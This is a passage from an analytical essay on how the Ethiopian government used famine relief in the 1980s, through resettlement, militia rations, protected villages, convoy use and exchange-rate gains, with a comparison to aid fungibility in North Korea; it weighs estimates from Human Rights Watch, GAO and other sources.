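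The evidence that the shortage was deliberate is mixed. Some of it may have been poor planning, since the RRC planned its deliveries about three months ahead and was short of trucks. The number of people receiving RRC rations in Wollo also dropped by 90 per cent in June, when resettlement had paused and officials had no quotas to fill. But a lack of trucks to Wollo cannot explain why large stocks of grain sat beside the empty transit centres that summer while people nearby went hungry. Another 7,500 tonnes set aside for Wollo waited at the port of Assab and then went to a central store at Nazareth, far to the south, for several months. Mitchell concluded that somebody above the RRC was deciding where its grain went.

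Tigray had 18 per cent of the people affected by famine but received 5.6 per cent of the wheat that the RRC sent out between April and August 1985, while Wollo had 32 per cent of the people and received 24 per cent of the wheat. The war made Tigray harder to reach, so its low share alone is weak evidence of intent. The orders to stop feeding people during recruitment are much stronger evidence, because they applied where food and staff had already arrived.

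### Korem, October 1985

Several organisations counted the people in the camp at Korem, where the authorities used this method. In August the RRC asked about 12,000 people in the camp, from the Maichew area, to go home. The Red Cross gave them seed and tools, and the authorities agreed to let them return to Korem each month for food. In October the authorities withdrew that permission, which left these families at home without food aid.

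On the night of 24 October the camp held about 25,000 people by MSF's count. Militiamen arrived before dawn, and by morning only about 6,000 remained and the rest had fled into the hills. The militia herded 600 people into an enclosure and drove them to the transit camp at Dessie, partly in trucks they had taken from Save the Children. On Sunday, after the story had reached the foreign press, a delegation from the UN and the agencies found about 13,000 people in the camp. Human Rights Watch puts the number who fled at 12,000 to 14,000, which looks closer to the number still missing on Sunday than to the number who ran. By Tuesday about 6,000 had still not come back, including 106 hospital patients.

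Kurt Jansson, who was leaving his post as head of the UN relief office, told reporters that about 6,000 people had fled and that it was not certain all 600 people taken from the camp had gone against their will. A UN official who inspected the camp said that most of those taken had bruises, and the Red Cross had reports of beatings. Three-quarters of the camp fled, which suggests that many residents feared being moved by force.

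The larger damage was probably to the relief effort, because resettlement could keep food from many more people than it moved. People who believed that a feeding centre was a trap stayed away from it and from the nearby market. Relief workers said at the time that Tigrayans were already avoiding the camps by December 1984.

The government was still using food to move people in 1988. According to Human Rights Watch, soldiers at Korem shot 20 people dead and forcibly resettled 3,000 on 8 February. Escaped settlers later said that officials had called them to the town to collect food or ration cards. The settlers gave different death tolls, and they spoke in territory held by the Tigrayan rebels of the TPLF, who had an interest in publicising their stories. But foreign relief staff had described the same events to the BBC at the time, and a visitor to the northern town of Seqota that June recorded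 in a diary one man's similar account of the trap.

### Rebels, collective farms and quotas

The TPLF said from the start that the real purpose of resettlement was to remove the people who supported it. Critics often describe this as draining the sea, a reference to Mao's saying that guerrillas live among the people like fish in the sea. One Tigrayan settler recalled his guards telling him that they would break everyone in his district because it supported the rebels. The settlements could also serve the army. Many were in western areas that had their own rebel movements, where a large population of dependent outsiders gave the government a foothold.

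The origins of the settlers complicate this explanation. In 1984 and 1985, 56 per cent of the settlers from Wollo came from Dessie Zuria and Kalu, two districts close to the main road where the drought was short. Thirteen per cent came from Wag and Lasta, the remote northern districts where the famine was much worse and the TPLF was active. A programme meant primarily to empty rebel territory would not have taken most of its people from government territory. But the army could not hold much of the rebel territory, so officials may have wanted people from Wag and Lasta and been unable to get them.

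These figures are stronger evidence against the claim that resettlement was famine relief. A relief programme might also have struggled to reach Wag and Lasta, but it would have had no good reason to move people from Dessie Zuria hundreds of miles away for life because of one bad season. The Tigrayan escapees in Cultural Survival's sample said that in 1984 they had grown, on average, 80 per cent of the cereals they needed, and that they owned more than 22 head of livestock when the army took them. Escapees may have been better off than other settlers, and herders sometimes exaggerate their losses, but many of these people were plainly not destitute.

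The CIA believed that the main motive for resettlement was collective farming. In its view, Mengistu had long wanted to bring peasants into state-run agriculture and used the famine to speed this up, with weakening the rebels as an added advantage. The design of the new settlements supports this view. Few farmers were joining collectives voluntarily. In one southern district that The Times visited, only 240 out of 5,000 had volunteered for even the first stage, whereas settlers who arrived with no land, oxen or grain could not refuse.

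Once the leadership had set a target, local officials had to produce a certain number of people, and the easiest to find lived near a road, needed food or had annoyed the chairman. Human Rights Watch argues that the programme developed momentum in this way, even though counter-insurgency mattered in planning it. That seems the best reading of the evidence. The leadership probably wanted to weaken the rebels and collectivise farming, but the quotas did more to determine who was resettled.

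Resettlement was also expensive. Cutler cites estimates of 1,400 to 5,000 birr for each settler. At the lower figure, moving 1.5 million people would have cost 2.1 billion birr, compared with a national budget of 2.9 billion in 1982. He suggests that restoring farmland in the north might well have achieved more for less money.

### How many people resettlement killed

Human Rights Watch estimates that resettlement killed at least about 50,000 people, beyond those the famine would have killed anyway. In its calculation, no more than about 17.5 in every thousand settlers would have died in a normal year, because most were adults in their prime, but at least 100 to 115 per thousand died in a year during resettlement.

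That rate comes mainly from Kidane's survey, which found 123 deaths per thousand among newly arrived settlers from Tigray and Wollo. Kidane attributed the deaths to the famine. Human Rights Watch blames resettlement instead, because people who had already spent months in the settlements were dying almost as fast, at 115 per thousand, and people from districts without famine were dying at similar rates. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on results that went unpublished because of political pressure. The RRC's records show 110 deaths per thousand in Gojjam and between 34 and 68 in four other provinces. They omit everyone who died in a transit camp, on the journey, or before settlement officials began registering deaths.

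About half the settlers came from famine districts, where hunger had already raised death rates to roughly three and a half times normal. Human Rights Watch attributes 14,000 extra deaths in this group to resettlement. The other half had not faced a raised risk of death, so it attributes nearly all of their excess deaths to resettlement, which adds 31,000. It counts another 5,000 people who died while escaping. At least 100,000 settlers went home, and refugees in Sudan reported that a fifth or more of those who fled died on the way. Human Rights Watch thought this rate too high for people who stayed inside Ethiopia and used a lower one, which it acknowledged was a guess.

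The total is a less firm minimum than it sounds. Applying the stated rates for one year to two groups of 300,000 people gives 12,000 to 16,000 deaths in the first and 25,000 to 29,000 in the second. Including deaths among the escapers brings the total to between about 41,000 and 50,000. But Human Rights Watch chose low rates and says that mid-range ones would raise the total by more than half. The calculation also leaves out an unknowable number of people who starved in the north because their food had gone to the settlements or because they were afraid to collect it.

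Cultural Survival had estimated that between 50,000 and 100,000 people had died by July 1985. This figure covers all deaths among settlers, not only those above the normal death rate. The refugees' accounts behind it include death rates from 33 to 270 per 10,000 people a day. At the lower rate, about 70 per cent of a settlement would die within a year, and at the higher rate, half would die in less than a month. Such rates can only have been brief peaks, but peaks like these did occur in the transit camps. Mitchell's report for August and September 1985, which Binet reprints, records an average of seven deaths a day at Lemi, a camp of 894 people, which is a daily rate of 78 per 10,000.

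Other estimates from inside Ethiopia fall in the same range. After a confidential survey of the settlements in mid-1985, Red Cross field workers estimated that 10 per cent of the settlers, or about 50,000 people, had died. In September Father Jack Finucane, who ran the Irish charity Concern's work in the country, told a private meeting that 15 to 20 per cent had died. A month later, in front of RRC officials, he said he did not believe such figures, but Concern's head office confirmed his original statement. MSF reached its figure of 100,000 by applying his percentage to half a million settlers, so it is not an independent estimate. The evidence for about 50,000 deaths is therefore better than the evidence for 100,000, though the higher number is not absurd.

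The historian Richard Pankhurst, Alula's father, who worked for an Ethiopian state institution, dismissed Cultural Survival's report as unscholarly and accused the researchers of selecting data to fit a political position. Jansson thought Pankhurst had convincingly debunked it. The objection is reasonable against any claim that all settlers were forced to move, because the researchers had spoken only to people who had left. It is much weaker against the death toll, which the Red Cross estimate and Kidane's survey broadly support without relying on refugees in Sudan.

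Jansson told Mengistu that the programme was badly planned, and he later wrote that he had never received a satisfactory explanation of the reports that force was used. He still urged Western governments to pay for it, because he thought it would otherwise fail and the settlers would suffer. Neither he nor Pankhurst offered an alternative count of deaths from resettlement. The UN relief office in Addis Ababa never produced one either, though it was willing to give large figures for deaths from the famine.

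## Food in the war: militias, protected villages and convoys

Besides resettling people from the north, the government also used relief in its war there. Officials paid local militias in donated grain and gave out food where soldiers could control the people who came for it. The army took relief trucks for its offensives and sent its supplies along the same roads as relief convoys.

### Wheat for the militias

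In June 1984, four months before the BBC film from Korem, Mengistu asked Dawit Wolde Giorgis, the head of the RRC, to divert grain to the armed forces and to the residents' associations of Addis Ababa. Dawit, who later defected, described the meeting in a 1987 address, *Scandal behind great famine*. He said he had tried to explain how bad the famine was, but Mengistu had silenced him with a tirade about keeping the soldiers and the capital satisfied until the anniversary celebrations were over.

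Dawit did not mention in this address that he had suggested giving the food to peasant militias instead of the regular army. He admitted it in his memoir two years later, in a passage Human Rights Watch quotes. Militiamen received no pay, and he felt that feeding them was like feeding peasants. Dawit had reasons to blame Mengistu, whose government accused him of embezzling hundreds of thousands of dollars in relief funds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Relief Aide Defected to West, Ethiopia Says*. But his admission about the militias is easier to believe than the rest of his account, because it makes him look worse.

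In June 1985, a year after the meeting, a UN food monitor in Eritrea found that militiamen were regularly receiving 90 kilograms of wheat a month, of which they ate about half and sold the rest. Ordinary civilians received 10 to 20 kilograms, and nothing when food was short, because the militia were served first. Officials hid the larger rations by entering six names on the ration list for every militiaman. Six ordinary rations of 15 kilograms make 90, so the list would have matched the stock. The monitor estimated that about a third of the relief in Eritrea was going to the militia.

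Yishak Tsegai, the government's deputy administrator for Eritrea, later confirmed to a reporter that militiamen had priority because they had no fixed salary. He said there were 20,000 of them, though Human Rights Watch thought it was closer to 50,000. Eritreans called them *milisha sirnai*, the wheat militia. The monitor's estimate is plausible for either number. Judging by its deliveries to Wollo and the two provinces' shares of its grain, the RRC was sending Eritrea very roughly 7,600 tonnes a month in mid-1985. A third of that would have supplied about 28,000 men with 90 kilograms each.

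The evidence is weaker for Tigray, where officials fed about 15,000 militiamen. Some of it comes from a visitor who went through the RRC's looted offices in the provincial capital in March 1989, after the TPLF had captured the town, and found many files listing militiamen who received assistance. She was reporting for the Emergency Relief Desk, a consortium that was hardly neutral because it supplied the cross-border operation.

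Jansson, the UN relief coordinator, chose not to publicise the monitor's report and denied press stories about diversion. He later admitted that militiamen had received relief food, but said that this "could not be considered wrong", because they would have been given food anyway as ordinary farmers. He had a point, since a farming family of six on the relief list might well have drawn 90 kilograms. But the militiamen's families often received regular rations as well, and other hungry families had neither priority nor enough grain to sell half of it. The extra food was a wage for fighting, which donors had not agreed to provide. Jansson's argument also does not explain why officials had to pad the lists.

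The evidence about regular soldiers is more scattered. In August 1985 the Times journalist Paul Vallely (1985), in *Evidence of a deliberate attempt by the Ethiopian government...*, reported that the army had angered senior UN officials by taking 4,500 tons of grain from international aid stocks "as a loan". This was about 0.5 per cent of the year's deliveries. Journalists and other visitors also repeatedly saw relief food in garrisons that the rebels had captured. At Afabet in 1988, the Canadian journalist Peter Worthington found flour sacks marked as a gift from Canada in the army's stores and in about a dozen shops.

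Marked sacks alone are weak evidence of diversion. The Spectator pointed out in 1985 that poor Ethiopians and military suppliers collected and reused empty aid bags, and some of the Canadian sacks at Afabet were serving as curtains. But reused bags are less likely to explain the stacks of flour in every shop, and Worthington heard that soldiers had secretly sold the flour to the shopkeepers. By 1989, soldiers and militiamen in Eritrea were selling so much relief food that traders were taking it across the battle lines into Tigray. This trade kept prices down in Tigray and fed people to whom the government had sent very little.

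### Five per cent of a very large operation

National estimates of diversion were much lower than a third. In late 1985 the UN put the rate at about 5 per cent. Stars and Stripes (March 1986) reported the UN emergency office's estimate that 95 per cent of the food aid could be accounted for. Kevin Delany, a spokesman for Catholic Relief Services, told the paper that his staff had never known large amounts to disappear, and that more food went missing on the docks of New York and Houston. Human Rights Watch also cites a GAO estimate of 4.3 per cent, which did not count food for the militia.

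These figures were based on limited checks. GAO's *An Overview of the Emergency Situation in Ethiopia* (1985), which describes a visit that February, reports that many officials said diversion was not a problem, but GAO did not test the controls of the RRC or the voluntary agencies. The US aid agency had only five permanent staff in the country, and they needed a security pass for every trip outside Addis Ababa.

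Even so, the national figures are compatible with the monitor's finding, because grain that a storeman issues against six names on a list has been accounted for. Eritrea also received only 21.5 per cent of the grain the RRC delivered between April and August 1985, according to Human Rights Watch's *Starving Tigray, 1984-88*. A third of that is about 7 per cent of the RRC's grain. The voluntary agencies distributed more than half of all relief and sent a smaller share of theirs to Eritrea, so the Eritrean militia probably received between 3 and 7 per cent of the national total. Adding GAO's 4.3 per cent gives roughly 7 to 11 per cent. Human Rights Watch thought it quite possible that the army and militia together had received no more than 5 to 10 per cent.

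Relief managers considered a 5 per cent loss normal, but that was enough food to matter in the war. Five per cent of the 975,000 tonnes that went to the government side in the main relief year is 48,750 tonnes. Human Rights Watch calculated that this would have fed 300,000 to 400,000 men, or the entire armed forces. Each man's share would have been between 120 and 160 kilograms for the year, which is most of what a soldier needed by the CIA's yardstick of 198 kilograms. At the Eritrean rate of 90 kilograms a month, the same grain would have paid about 45,000 militiamen for a year. These calculations do not prove that soldiers received the whole 5 per cent.

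### Rations and protected villages

Relief in Eritrea was fairly generous from 1985 onwards, but outside the towns it was tied to protected villages, settlements where the army gathered rural people under its control. To get food, people had to bring their whole families and register, often for a fee of 5 birr. Officials then handed out small, frequent rations, so a family could never collect enough to go home and live on. Most distribution centres were protected villages, with a curfew, one or two permitted entrances and a ring of anti-personnel mines.

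A family that received its full ration was still living where soldiers could watch it, and could no longer feed or shelter rebel fighters.

The army also threatened people who went to the rebels for food. In March 1986 Said Ali Mohamed told a researcher that soldiers surrounded his village and would kill him if they learned he had collected rebel relief. He planned to hide the food in the hills and fetch a little at a time. Such a laborious plan suggests that his fear was real, though he had reason to stress the army's cruelty because he was speaking at a centre run by the Eritrean Relief Association, the EPLF's relief wing.

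It is less certain how tightly the system held people. MERIP, an American research group whose 1987 account was sympathetic to the rebel fronts, wrote that Catholic Relief Services' centres in Eritrea let farmers collect food and return to their villages in EPLF territory, and that the authorities treated them relatively well as they crossed the lines. This account conflicts with Human Rights Watch's description, and is all the more persuasive because it does not suit MERIP's sympathies. Both may be right if Catholic Relief Services' centres were more relaxed than the government's distributions, or if the rules became stricter after 1985.

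In Tigray the government made little effort to win people over with food. It kept its garrisons supplied and sent little to anyone else. Human Rights Watch calculates that needy Eritreans received about ten times as much RRC grain per head as needy Tigrayans. It bases this ratio on its view that the RRC's figures left out at least a million hungry Tigrayans. On the RRC's own count the ratio is nearer six to one, which is still hard to explain by need, since the famine was worse in Tigray.

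In August 1985 the UN claimed that relief was reaching 75 per cent of the needy people in Tigray, or 1,126,468 people, with rations of 5 to 15 kilograms a month. It based this on a four-day tour of army garrisons its staff made with senior government officials in July. The RRC distributed 569 tonnes in the province in August, enough for about 114,000 people at the smallest ration. World Vision, the main voluntary agency there, was well short of its target of 180,000 recipients. Together they could not have fed much more than a quarter of the number the UN claimed.

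### Food for the North

In March 1985, having largely given up on a bigger cross-border operation, the US government proposed Food for the North. American charities would distribute American food in the war zones from the government side, with Catholic Relief Services working in Eritrea and World Vision in Tigray. According to MERIP, the programme had about $27 million in aid for 350,000 people. It had six feeding centres, each in a key garrison town.

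The Americans committed themselves before they had the Ethiopian government's full cooperation, so the government could largely set the terms. It was reluctant at first, and by April it had agreed to only one of the three centres World Vision had planned in Tigray. It became enthusiastic after the army's success in Eritrea that August, and an American aid official said it was now encouraging the charities to expand.

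Barentu, in western Eritrea, shows why critics objected. Catholic Relief Services had run a feeding programme there for a few months when the EPLF captured the town in July 1985. The charity left with the retreating army. When the army retook Barentu some weeks later, the charity resumed its programme within hours, according to MERIP, or within a few days, according to another critic. The town was a major road junction in one of the most thinly populated areas of Eritrea, although the nomads and farmers who lived there did need help.

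Catholic Relief Services and USAID replied that people had to be fed whatever the military consequences. They said the EPLF was happy for anyone to feed Eritreans, and a few months of emergency food would not win people over after 25 years of bloody war. They were probably right that food would not change loyalties, since the EPLF grew from 12,000 fighters in 1984 to about 30,000 in 1987, and almost 250,000 Eritreans sought refuge in Sudan rather than stay and rely on the government's centres.

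But the army could benefit without winning anyone's loyalty. Food sustained the garrison towns, and foreign staff made them harder to attack. Human Rights Watch argues that, for the government, the main purpose of the aid agencies in Tigray was to protect garrisons, because the TPLF would lose more from bad publicity than it could gain by taking a town with a relief agency in it. The government's requests fit this explanation. When the army captured the TPLF stronghold of Sheraro in April 1985, officials asked World Vision to open a feeding centre there, but the TPLF retook the town before the charity could respond.

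They also wanted agencies to work in Seqota, which the army had captured the same month, and proposed moving people there from the camp at Korem. A senior relief worker told Vallely that this was crazy, because the authorities could not get enough food to Korem and Seqota was nine hours further along a bad road. The agencies opposed the move but agreed to start programmes in Seqota.

Agency staff were in danger in garrison towns. In March 1986 the TPLF and an allied movement attacked one of them, Alamata in northern Wollo, killing two World Vision employees and wounding four. The TPLF called the killings a mistake and pointed to the town's military role, but witnesses said they were deliberate. World Vision's programme in Tigray stopped. When the same forces retook Seqota that December, a Red Cross feeding programme closed, and relief workers and diplomats protested loudly.

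The government showed far less concern for feeding centres once it had lost the towns. The TPLF captured Wukro in early 1988 and let the remaining Red Cross staff hand out the food that was left. On 8 April, between 25,000 and 30,000 people gathered near a large tent marked with a red cross. Government aircraft bombed the town that afternoon, then returned and dropped cluster munitions on people as they fled, killing about 100. This account comes from a food monitor for a German medical charity, who counted the bomb craters in one street. The Los Angeles Times' *Ethiopia Napalm Raid Told* relayed a TPLF claim that aircraft had also dropped napalm on the town, destroyed relief supplies and killed or wounded 31 people. Human Rights Watch records a second raid on 13 April in which 31 people died, but only the TPLF reported napalm.

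### Trucks and roads

Officials told GAO during its February 1985 visit that Ethiopia had enough food in the country but too few trucks to distribute it. The army and the resettlement programme competed with relief for the same vehicles. The CIA's *African Famine*, a November 1985 intelligence estimate, found that resettlement had taken priority over emergency feeding in transport and food distribution during the previous year.

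In August 1985 the army commandeered all transport in Eritrea for an offensive. The RRC's distributions in Eritrea and Tigray fell from 14,122 tonnes in July to 2,069 in August. July had been by far the best month so far, which somewhat exaggerates the drop. But at 15 kilograms a person, 2,069 tonnes would have fed about 138,000 people, and the government itself counted 2.4 million at risk in the two provinces. Food was available elsewhere, since distributions in the southern and central provinces rose by 76 per cent that month.

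One aim of the offensive was to cut the Eritrean Relief Association's supply line from Sudan, and on 25 August the army closed the route through the Sudanese town of Kassala. The association estimated that it had lost 20,000 tonnes of food to the army. That seems high, since it would be a quarter of everything the cross-border operation carried in a year, and nobody independent checked the estimate. The association also gave a later figure of 3,500 tons for food confiscated by soldiers from the beginning of 1986. Both figures may be exaggerated, but the association probably did lose a lot of food when the army captured a major supply route.

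The army also used relief traffic to test whether roads were safe. Where it expected EPLF fighters, it often sent civilian buses or relief trucks ahead and let military vehicles follow only if the first vehicles got through. Other convoys mixed relief and military vehicles, which were often hard to tell apart.

On 23 October 1987 the EPLF attacked a convoy south of Asmara, the Eritrean capital. Human Rights Watch reported that the convoy had 34 trucks, 23 of them carrying relief food, much of it from Band Aid. The fighters drained the fuel tanks, poured the fuel over the vehicles and burned them. One driver died. Time reported 25 trucks with 674 tonnes of food, half of which burned. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting famine in Ethiopia gets tougher* put the loss at 450 tons. Some reports said the attack also destroyed 40 per cent of the UN's long-haul trucks in Eritrea and Tigray,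 which may have mattered more than the loss of the grain.

An EPLF spokesman in Washington called the attack a "good thing" and said that three of the trucks had carried bombs and ammunition. Michael Priestley, who by then ran the UN relief office, denied any military involvement. His evidence about the ammunition is stronger, because he examined the wreckage a day later and questioned the drivers, while the EPLF never substantiated its claim. But Priestley could work in Ethiopia only as long as the government allowed it. His denial also does not settle whether the fighters could have recognised a relief convoy. Commercial and government vehicles were travelling with the relief trucks, whose only markings were small stickers on the doors.

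The government rejected a safe-passage agreement within days. Relief groups and the EPLF then worked out a more modest plan in Khartoum. Large flags would mark the start and end of a convoy's relief section, the EPLF would receive advance warning, and its fighters would try to spare the food. The British embassy passed the plan to Priestley, who rejected it. After that, the safety of the trucks depended on informal messages between the agencies and the EPLF.

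The evidence suggests that clear marking would have helped protect relief trucks. The EPLF burned more of them in December 1987 and January 1988, and there is no sign that it tried to separate them from the military vehicles travelling with them. But it did not attack any marked relief convoy that travelled without military vehicles. In March 1988 a rebel group allied to the TPLF destroyed three unmarked green relief trucks in eastern Gonder but let the four white UN trucks with them go on.

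Human Rights Watch partly defends the EPLF. It estimates that relief supplied at most a tenth of what rural people lived on, while the army was attacking the farms, markets and wages that supplied the rest. On this view, attacks on convoys made people hungrier but also weakened a policy that was doing more harm. The argument about priorities is reasonable, but it is a poor defence of burning the grain. The EPLF could have attacked the army and still let marked food through, as UN and other relief officials said in 1987 that rebels normally did.

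### What the rebels gained

The rebel fronts also benefited from relief. The local committees fed poor people, including farmers who served in the rebel militias. Other recipients gave some of their food to fighters under social pressure, though without direct coercion. As on the government side, it is hard to say whether a hungry farmer who served in a militia was a proper recipient.

The Ethiopian government, defectors from the fronts and Jansson made the more serious allegation that the fronts sent relief straight to their fighters and prisoner-of-war camps. Human Rights Watch wrote in 1991 that nobody had confirmed this. All these accusers had a reason to make the charge, although that does not make it false. The BBC later broadcast former TPLF members' claims about aid money. International agencies often sent monitors with cross-border consignments, and monitoring was more intensive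 than on the government side, but the donors never asked for a comprehensive independent account of where their food had gone. Five per cent of the 80,000 tonnes that crossed the border in the main relief year would have fed about 20,000 people at 198 kilograms each, or about half of the two fronts' fighters by Human Rights Watch's estimate.

The fronts could also obstruct relief. In March 1985 the EPLF fell out with the TPLF and closed the main road from Tigray to Sudan, which ran through Eritrea. Starving Tigrayans had to take a longer and more dangerous route through Gonder.

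These people were part of an evacuation that the TPLF organised from late 1984, with feeding centres along a route that took four to five weeks to walk. About 189,000 people reached Sudan, where an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 Tigrayans died in refugee camps. Some observers compared the evacuation to the government's resettlement programme. Human Rights Watch rejects the comparison because it found no evidence of force and the TPLF helped people return. It accepts, however, that the evacuation probably caused deaths.

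Depopulation also hurt the TPLF militarily. In early 1985 the army advanced more easily through emptied districts, where few villagers remained to feed the rebels or bring them information. The TPLF concluded that guerrillas could not survive without a population around them, and then tried to keep people at home. Food from Sudan let people stay in their villages, and Human Rights Watch considers this the main strategic benefit of relief for both rebel fronts. It also says that aid contributed proportionately much less to the rebels' war effort than to the government's. That is probably true of food eaten by fighters, but less certain overall, because the fronts depended on inhabited villages far more than the army did.

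## Money earned and money freed

The Ethiopian government could also profit from food aid that reached everyone donors meant to feed. It earned money from the relief operation through its exchange rate and its charges. The aid may also have freed money the government would otherwise have spent on food, an effect economists call fungibility. Someone with the right records could calculate how much the government earned, but not how much it saved.

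### Ten million dollars at the official rate

Relief agencies in Ethiopia needed birr, the local currency, to pay staff and other local costs. According to Human Rights Watch, they changed their money at the official rate of 2.07 birr to the dollar, while the market rate was two to three times higher. At the official rate, 10 million dollars bought 20.7 million birr. If the market rate was twice as high, the same birr would have cost only 5 million dollars on the market, so the state gained the other 5 million.

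| Market rate (birr to the dollar) | Birr that $10 million would buy at that rate | Market value of the 20.7 million birr received | Gain to the state | Gain as a tax on the value received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.14 (twice the official rate) | 41.4 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | 100% |
| 5.18 (two and a half times) | 51.8 million | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | 150% |
| 6.21 (three times) | 62.1 million | $3.3 million | $6.7 million | 200% |

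Human Rights Watch puts this tax at 100 to 150 per cent, which fits a market rate of up to two and a half times the official rate, but not three times. The table may overstate the gain somewhat, because the market price of a dollar would probably have dropped if the agencies had sold all their dollars there. The agencies also lost less whenever they bought something at a price the state held down.

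The Ethiopian government could print birr, but it needed dollars to pay for imports. The relief operation would have brought in dollars even at a fair exchange rate, but the official rate let the state give up far fewer birr for them. The state also collected port charges, import duties and licence fees. Some payments to a government cover a real cost, as WFP's fuel subsidy in North Korea did, so the government gains only the amount above that cost.

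Human Rights Watch thought the exchange rate was perhaps the most important way relief helped the government's war effort, and even its survival. It says the income from the exchange rate became the government's major source of foreign exchange, but gives no total. The claim is hard to check because much of the aid was grain, which nobody had to change into birr. According to GAO, food made up $172.4 million of the $209.9 million in aid that the United States committed between October 1982 and early March 1985. The state could charge for landing that food, but it could profit from the exchange rate only on cash.

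The rebels' relief associations changed their foreign currency in Saudi Arabia at close to the market rate, but in late 1989 and early 1990 the rate they used differed from it by about 40 per cent. When an American monitor noticed, the Eritrean Relief Association apologised and returned the money. A dollar spent on local costs bought two to three times as many birr on the rebel side as on the government side, although donors generally thought the government route was cheaper.

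### What the government would have bought anyway

Fungibility has a simple formula:

Resources freed = purchases the government would have made without aid − purchases it made with aid

Suppose that without aid a government would have bought 100,000 tonnes of grain in a famine year. Donors send 150,000 tonnes, and the government buys only 40,000. The aid has freed the money that would have bought the other 60,000 tonnes, and the government can spend it on anything. The country ends up with 190,000 tonnes instead of 100,000, so 150,000 tonnes of aid has added only 90,000 to the food supply.

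The 40,000 tonnes should appear in the trade statistics, but there is no record of the 100,000 tonnes because that is what the government would have bought without aid. An analyst has to guess the figure, usually from what the government bought in an earlier year. That assumes nothing else has changed, but a famine tends to come with failed harvests, lost export earnings and unpaid debts, all of which affect what a government can buy.

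Under the formula, aid cannot free more money than the government would otherwise have spent, so a government that cares less about its hungry people saves less when somebody else feeds them.

GAO reported in April 1985 that the Ethiopian government had not imported food for three years. Many donors suspected that it was relying on donated food instead of buying its own. Many US officials argued that the donations saved foreign exchange, which the government could spend on military and inessential imports while concentrating its own funds on the war in the north. GAO described this concern as unresolved and frequently debated.

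Until November 1984 the United States dealt with the concern by sending food only through charities and international organisations. That kept the grain out of the Ethiopian government's hands but did not address fungibility. If the government would otherwise have fed a village, it saves the same amount whether a charity or the RRC distributes the donated food.

The three years without food imports are better evidence that the government was indifferent than that aid saved it money. The United States committed only about 14,000 tonnes of food in the 1983 financial year and 41,000 in the next, yet the government still did not buy food for the people who were starving. It is hard to believe it would have bought anything close to the 975,000 tonnes that donors delivered to its side in the main relief year. In most of the rural north, aid probably freed no government money, because the government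 would have let people starve without it.

The reply is weaker for the army and the residents of the capital, whom Mengistu did want to feed. At 450 dollars a tonne, the 12,000 tonnes of grain that Addis Ababa was receiving each month in mid-1985 were worth 5.4 million dollars. If donors supplied all of it and the government would otherwise have imported it, the government saved about 65 million dollars a year, or less if commercial grain was cheaper. Wheat for the militias may also have saved the government from paying them in some other way.

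Aid can free grain as well as money. Donors complained that the government would not release its own food stocks for relief, and their shipments made it easier for the government to keep those stocks. The US officials were therefore probably right that aid saved the government something, but the saving was likely a small part of the aid's value.

### Grain imports and fighter aircraft in North Korea

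North Korea's government had been importing grain before the aid arrived, so its later imports can be compared with an earlier figure. In their 2005 report, Haggard and Noland argued that the government cut its commercial grain imports as aid came in, to less than 200,000 tonnes in 1999. They say it used the aid largely to save foreign currency, which it could then spend on other priorities, including weapons and luxuries for the elite.

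Haggard and Noland (2007) set out the argument at greater length in *Famine in North Korea*, using 1993 as the benchmark for what the government could have kept buying. A table in the book, from earlier work by Cho and Zang, gives total grain imports by country of origin. The right-hand column below is the sum of imports from China, Syria and Thailand. It excludes Japan, the European Union and the table's "other" category, which includes food aid from international organisations.

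| Year | Total grain imports (thousand tonnes) | From China, Syria and Thailand (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,093 | 818 |
| 1994 | 490 | 357 |
| 1995 | 962 | 315 |
| 1996 | 1,050 | 717 |
| 1997 | 1,630 | 939 |

Imports fell by 603,000 tonnes in 1994, but the first aid ship did not sail until June 1995, so aid cannot have caused the decline. China, which had begun to demand cash and then cut its maize exports, accounted for 435,000 tonnes of the decline. Haggard and Noland themselves consider Chinese trade policy a plausible trigger for the famine.

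The choice of year therefore makes a large difference. If the government would have kept importing at the 1993 level without aid, aid reduced its 1999 purchases by about 900,000 tonnes. If it would have imported at the 1994 level, the reduction was about 290,000 tonnes. Imports averaged about 926,000 tonnes a year between 1991 and 1994, so 1993 was not unusually high. But that year came before China's cuts, and North Korea was a poor credit risk, with foreign debts of about $11.9 billion by 1997.

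The table also does not show purchases falling as soon as aid arrived. Grain imports from China, Syria and Thailand nearly tripled between 1995 and 1997. Most of this grain came from China, which donated some of it or sold it at subsidised prices. North Korea was buying more as aid increased if most of the Chinese grain was commercial, but may already have been buying less if most of it was aid. Haggard and Noland say that commercial imports rose somewhat as the famine began and fell once the aid campaign took off. They also note that two main sources on Chinese grain shipments give significantly different figures after 1998, for unknown reasons.

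One objection, which Haggard and Noland attribute to Lim, is that the whole economy was shrinking and imports of every kind were falling. They answer that commercial food imports fell much further than total imports and stayed almost flat when total imports later recovered. The recovery is their best evidence, because by then the government could afford more foreign goods and was choosing not to buy grain. It kept importing small quantities of cakes, pastries and biscuits, presumably for the elite.

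Donors' behaviour may also explain part of the pattern. Haggard and Noland accept that North Korea would probably have received less aid if it had bought more grain, so low imports may have attracted aid as well as resulting from it. The government also had a good reason not to buy grain, since each tonne it bought might have reduced the amount it received free.

The argument that an indifferent government would have bought nothing is much less convincing for North Korea than for Ethiopia. Whatever its motives, the North Korean government had imported hundreds of thousands of tonnes of grain a year before the aid programme began. Aid probably replaced a good deal of commercial grain imports by 1999, though the figure of 900,000 tonnes looks too high.

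Haggard and Noland also calculate that if food imports had stayed at the 1993 level, North Korea could have met its minimum food needs every year without aid. With the aid it received, it could also have met normal demand. They admit that the second scenario is arguably unrealistic, because donors might have sent less. Both scenarios also assume that the government shared the food evenly, which it did not do.

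Haggard and Noland's main example of where the money went is North Korea's purchase of 40 MiG-21 fighters and eight military helicopters from Kazakhstan in 1999. The purchase shows that the government was spending foreign currency on weapons while people were short of food. It does not show that aid paid for the aircraft, since the government might have bought them without aid and imported even less food. Haggard and Noland give no price, so it is impossible to say how much grain the same money would have bought. The aircraft may have been cheap, since the MiG-21 was a 1950s design.

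Such savings need not be harmful. North Korea needed about 700,000 tonnes of fertiliser nutrients a year and had 210,000 in 2000. A government that spent its savings on fertiliser might have produced more food than it had stopped importing. Haggard and Noland make a similar argument, but say that it would justify cutting imports only if people already had enough to eat.

### Does food aid prolong civil wars?

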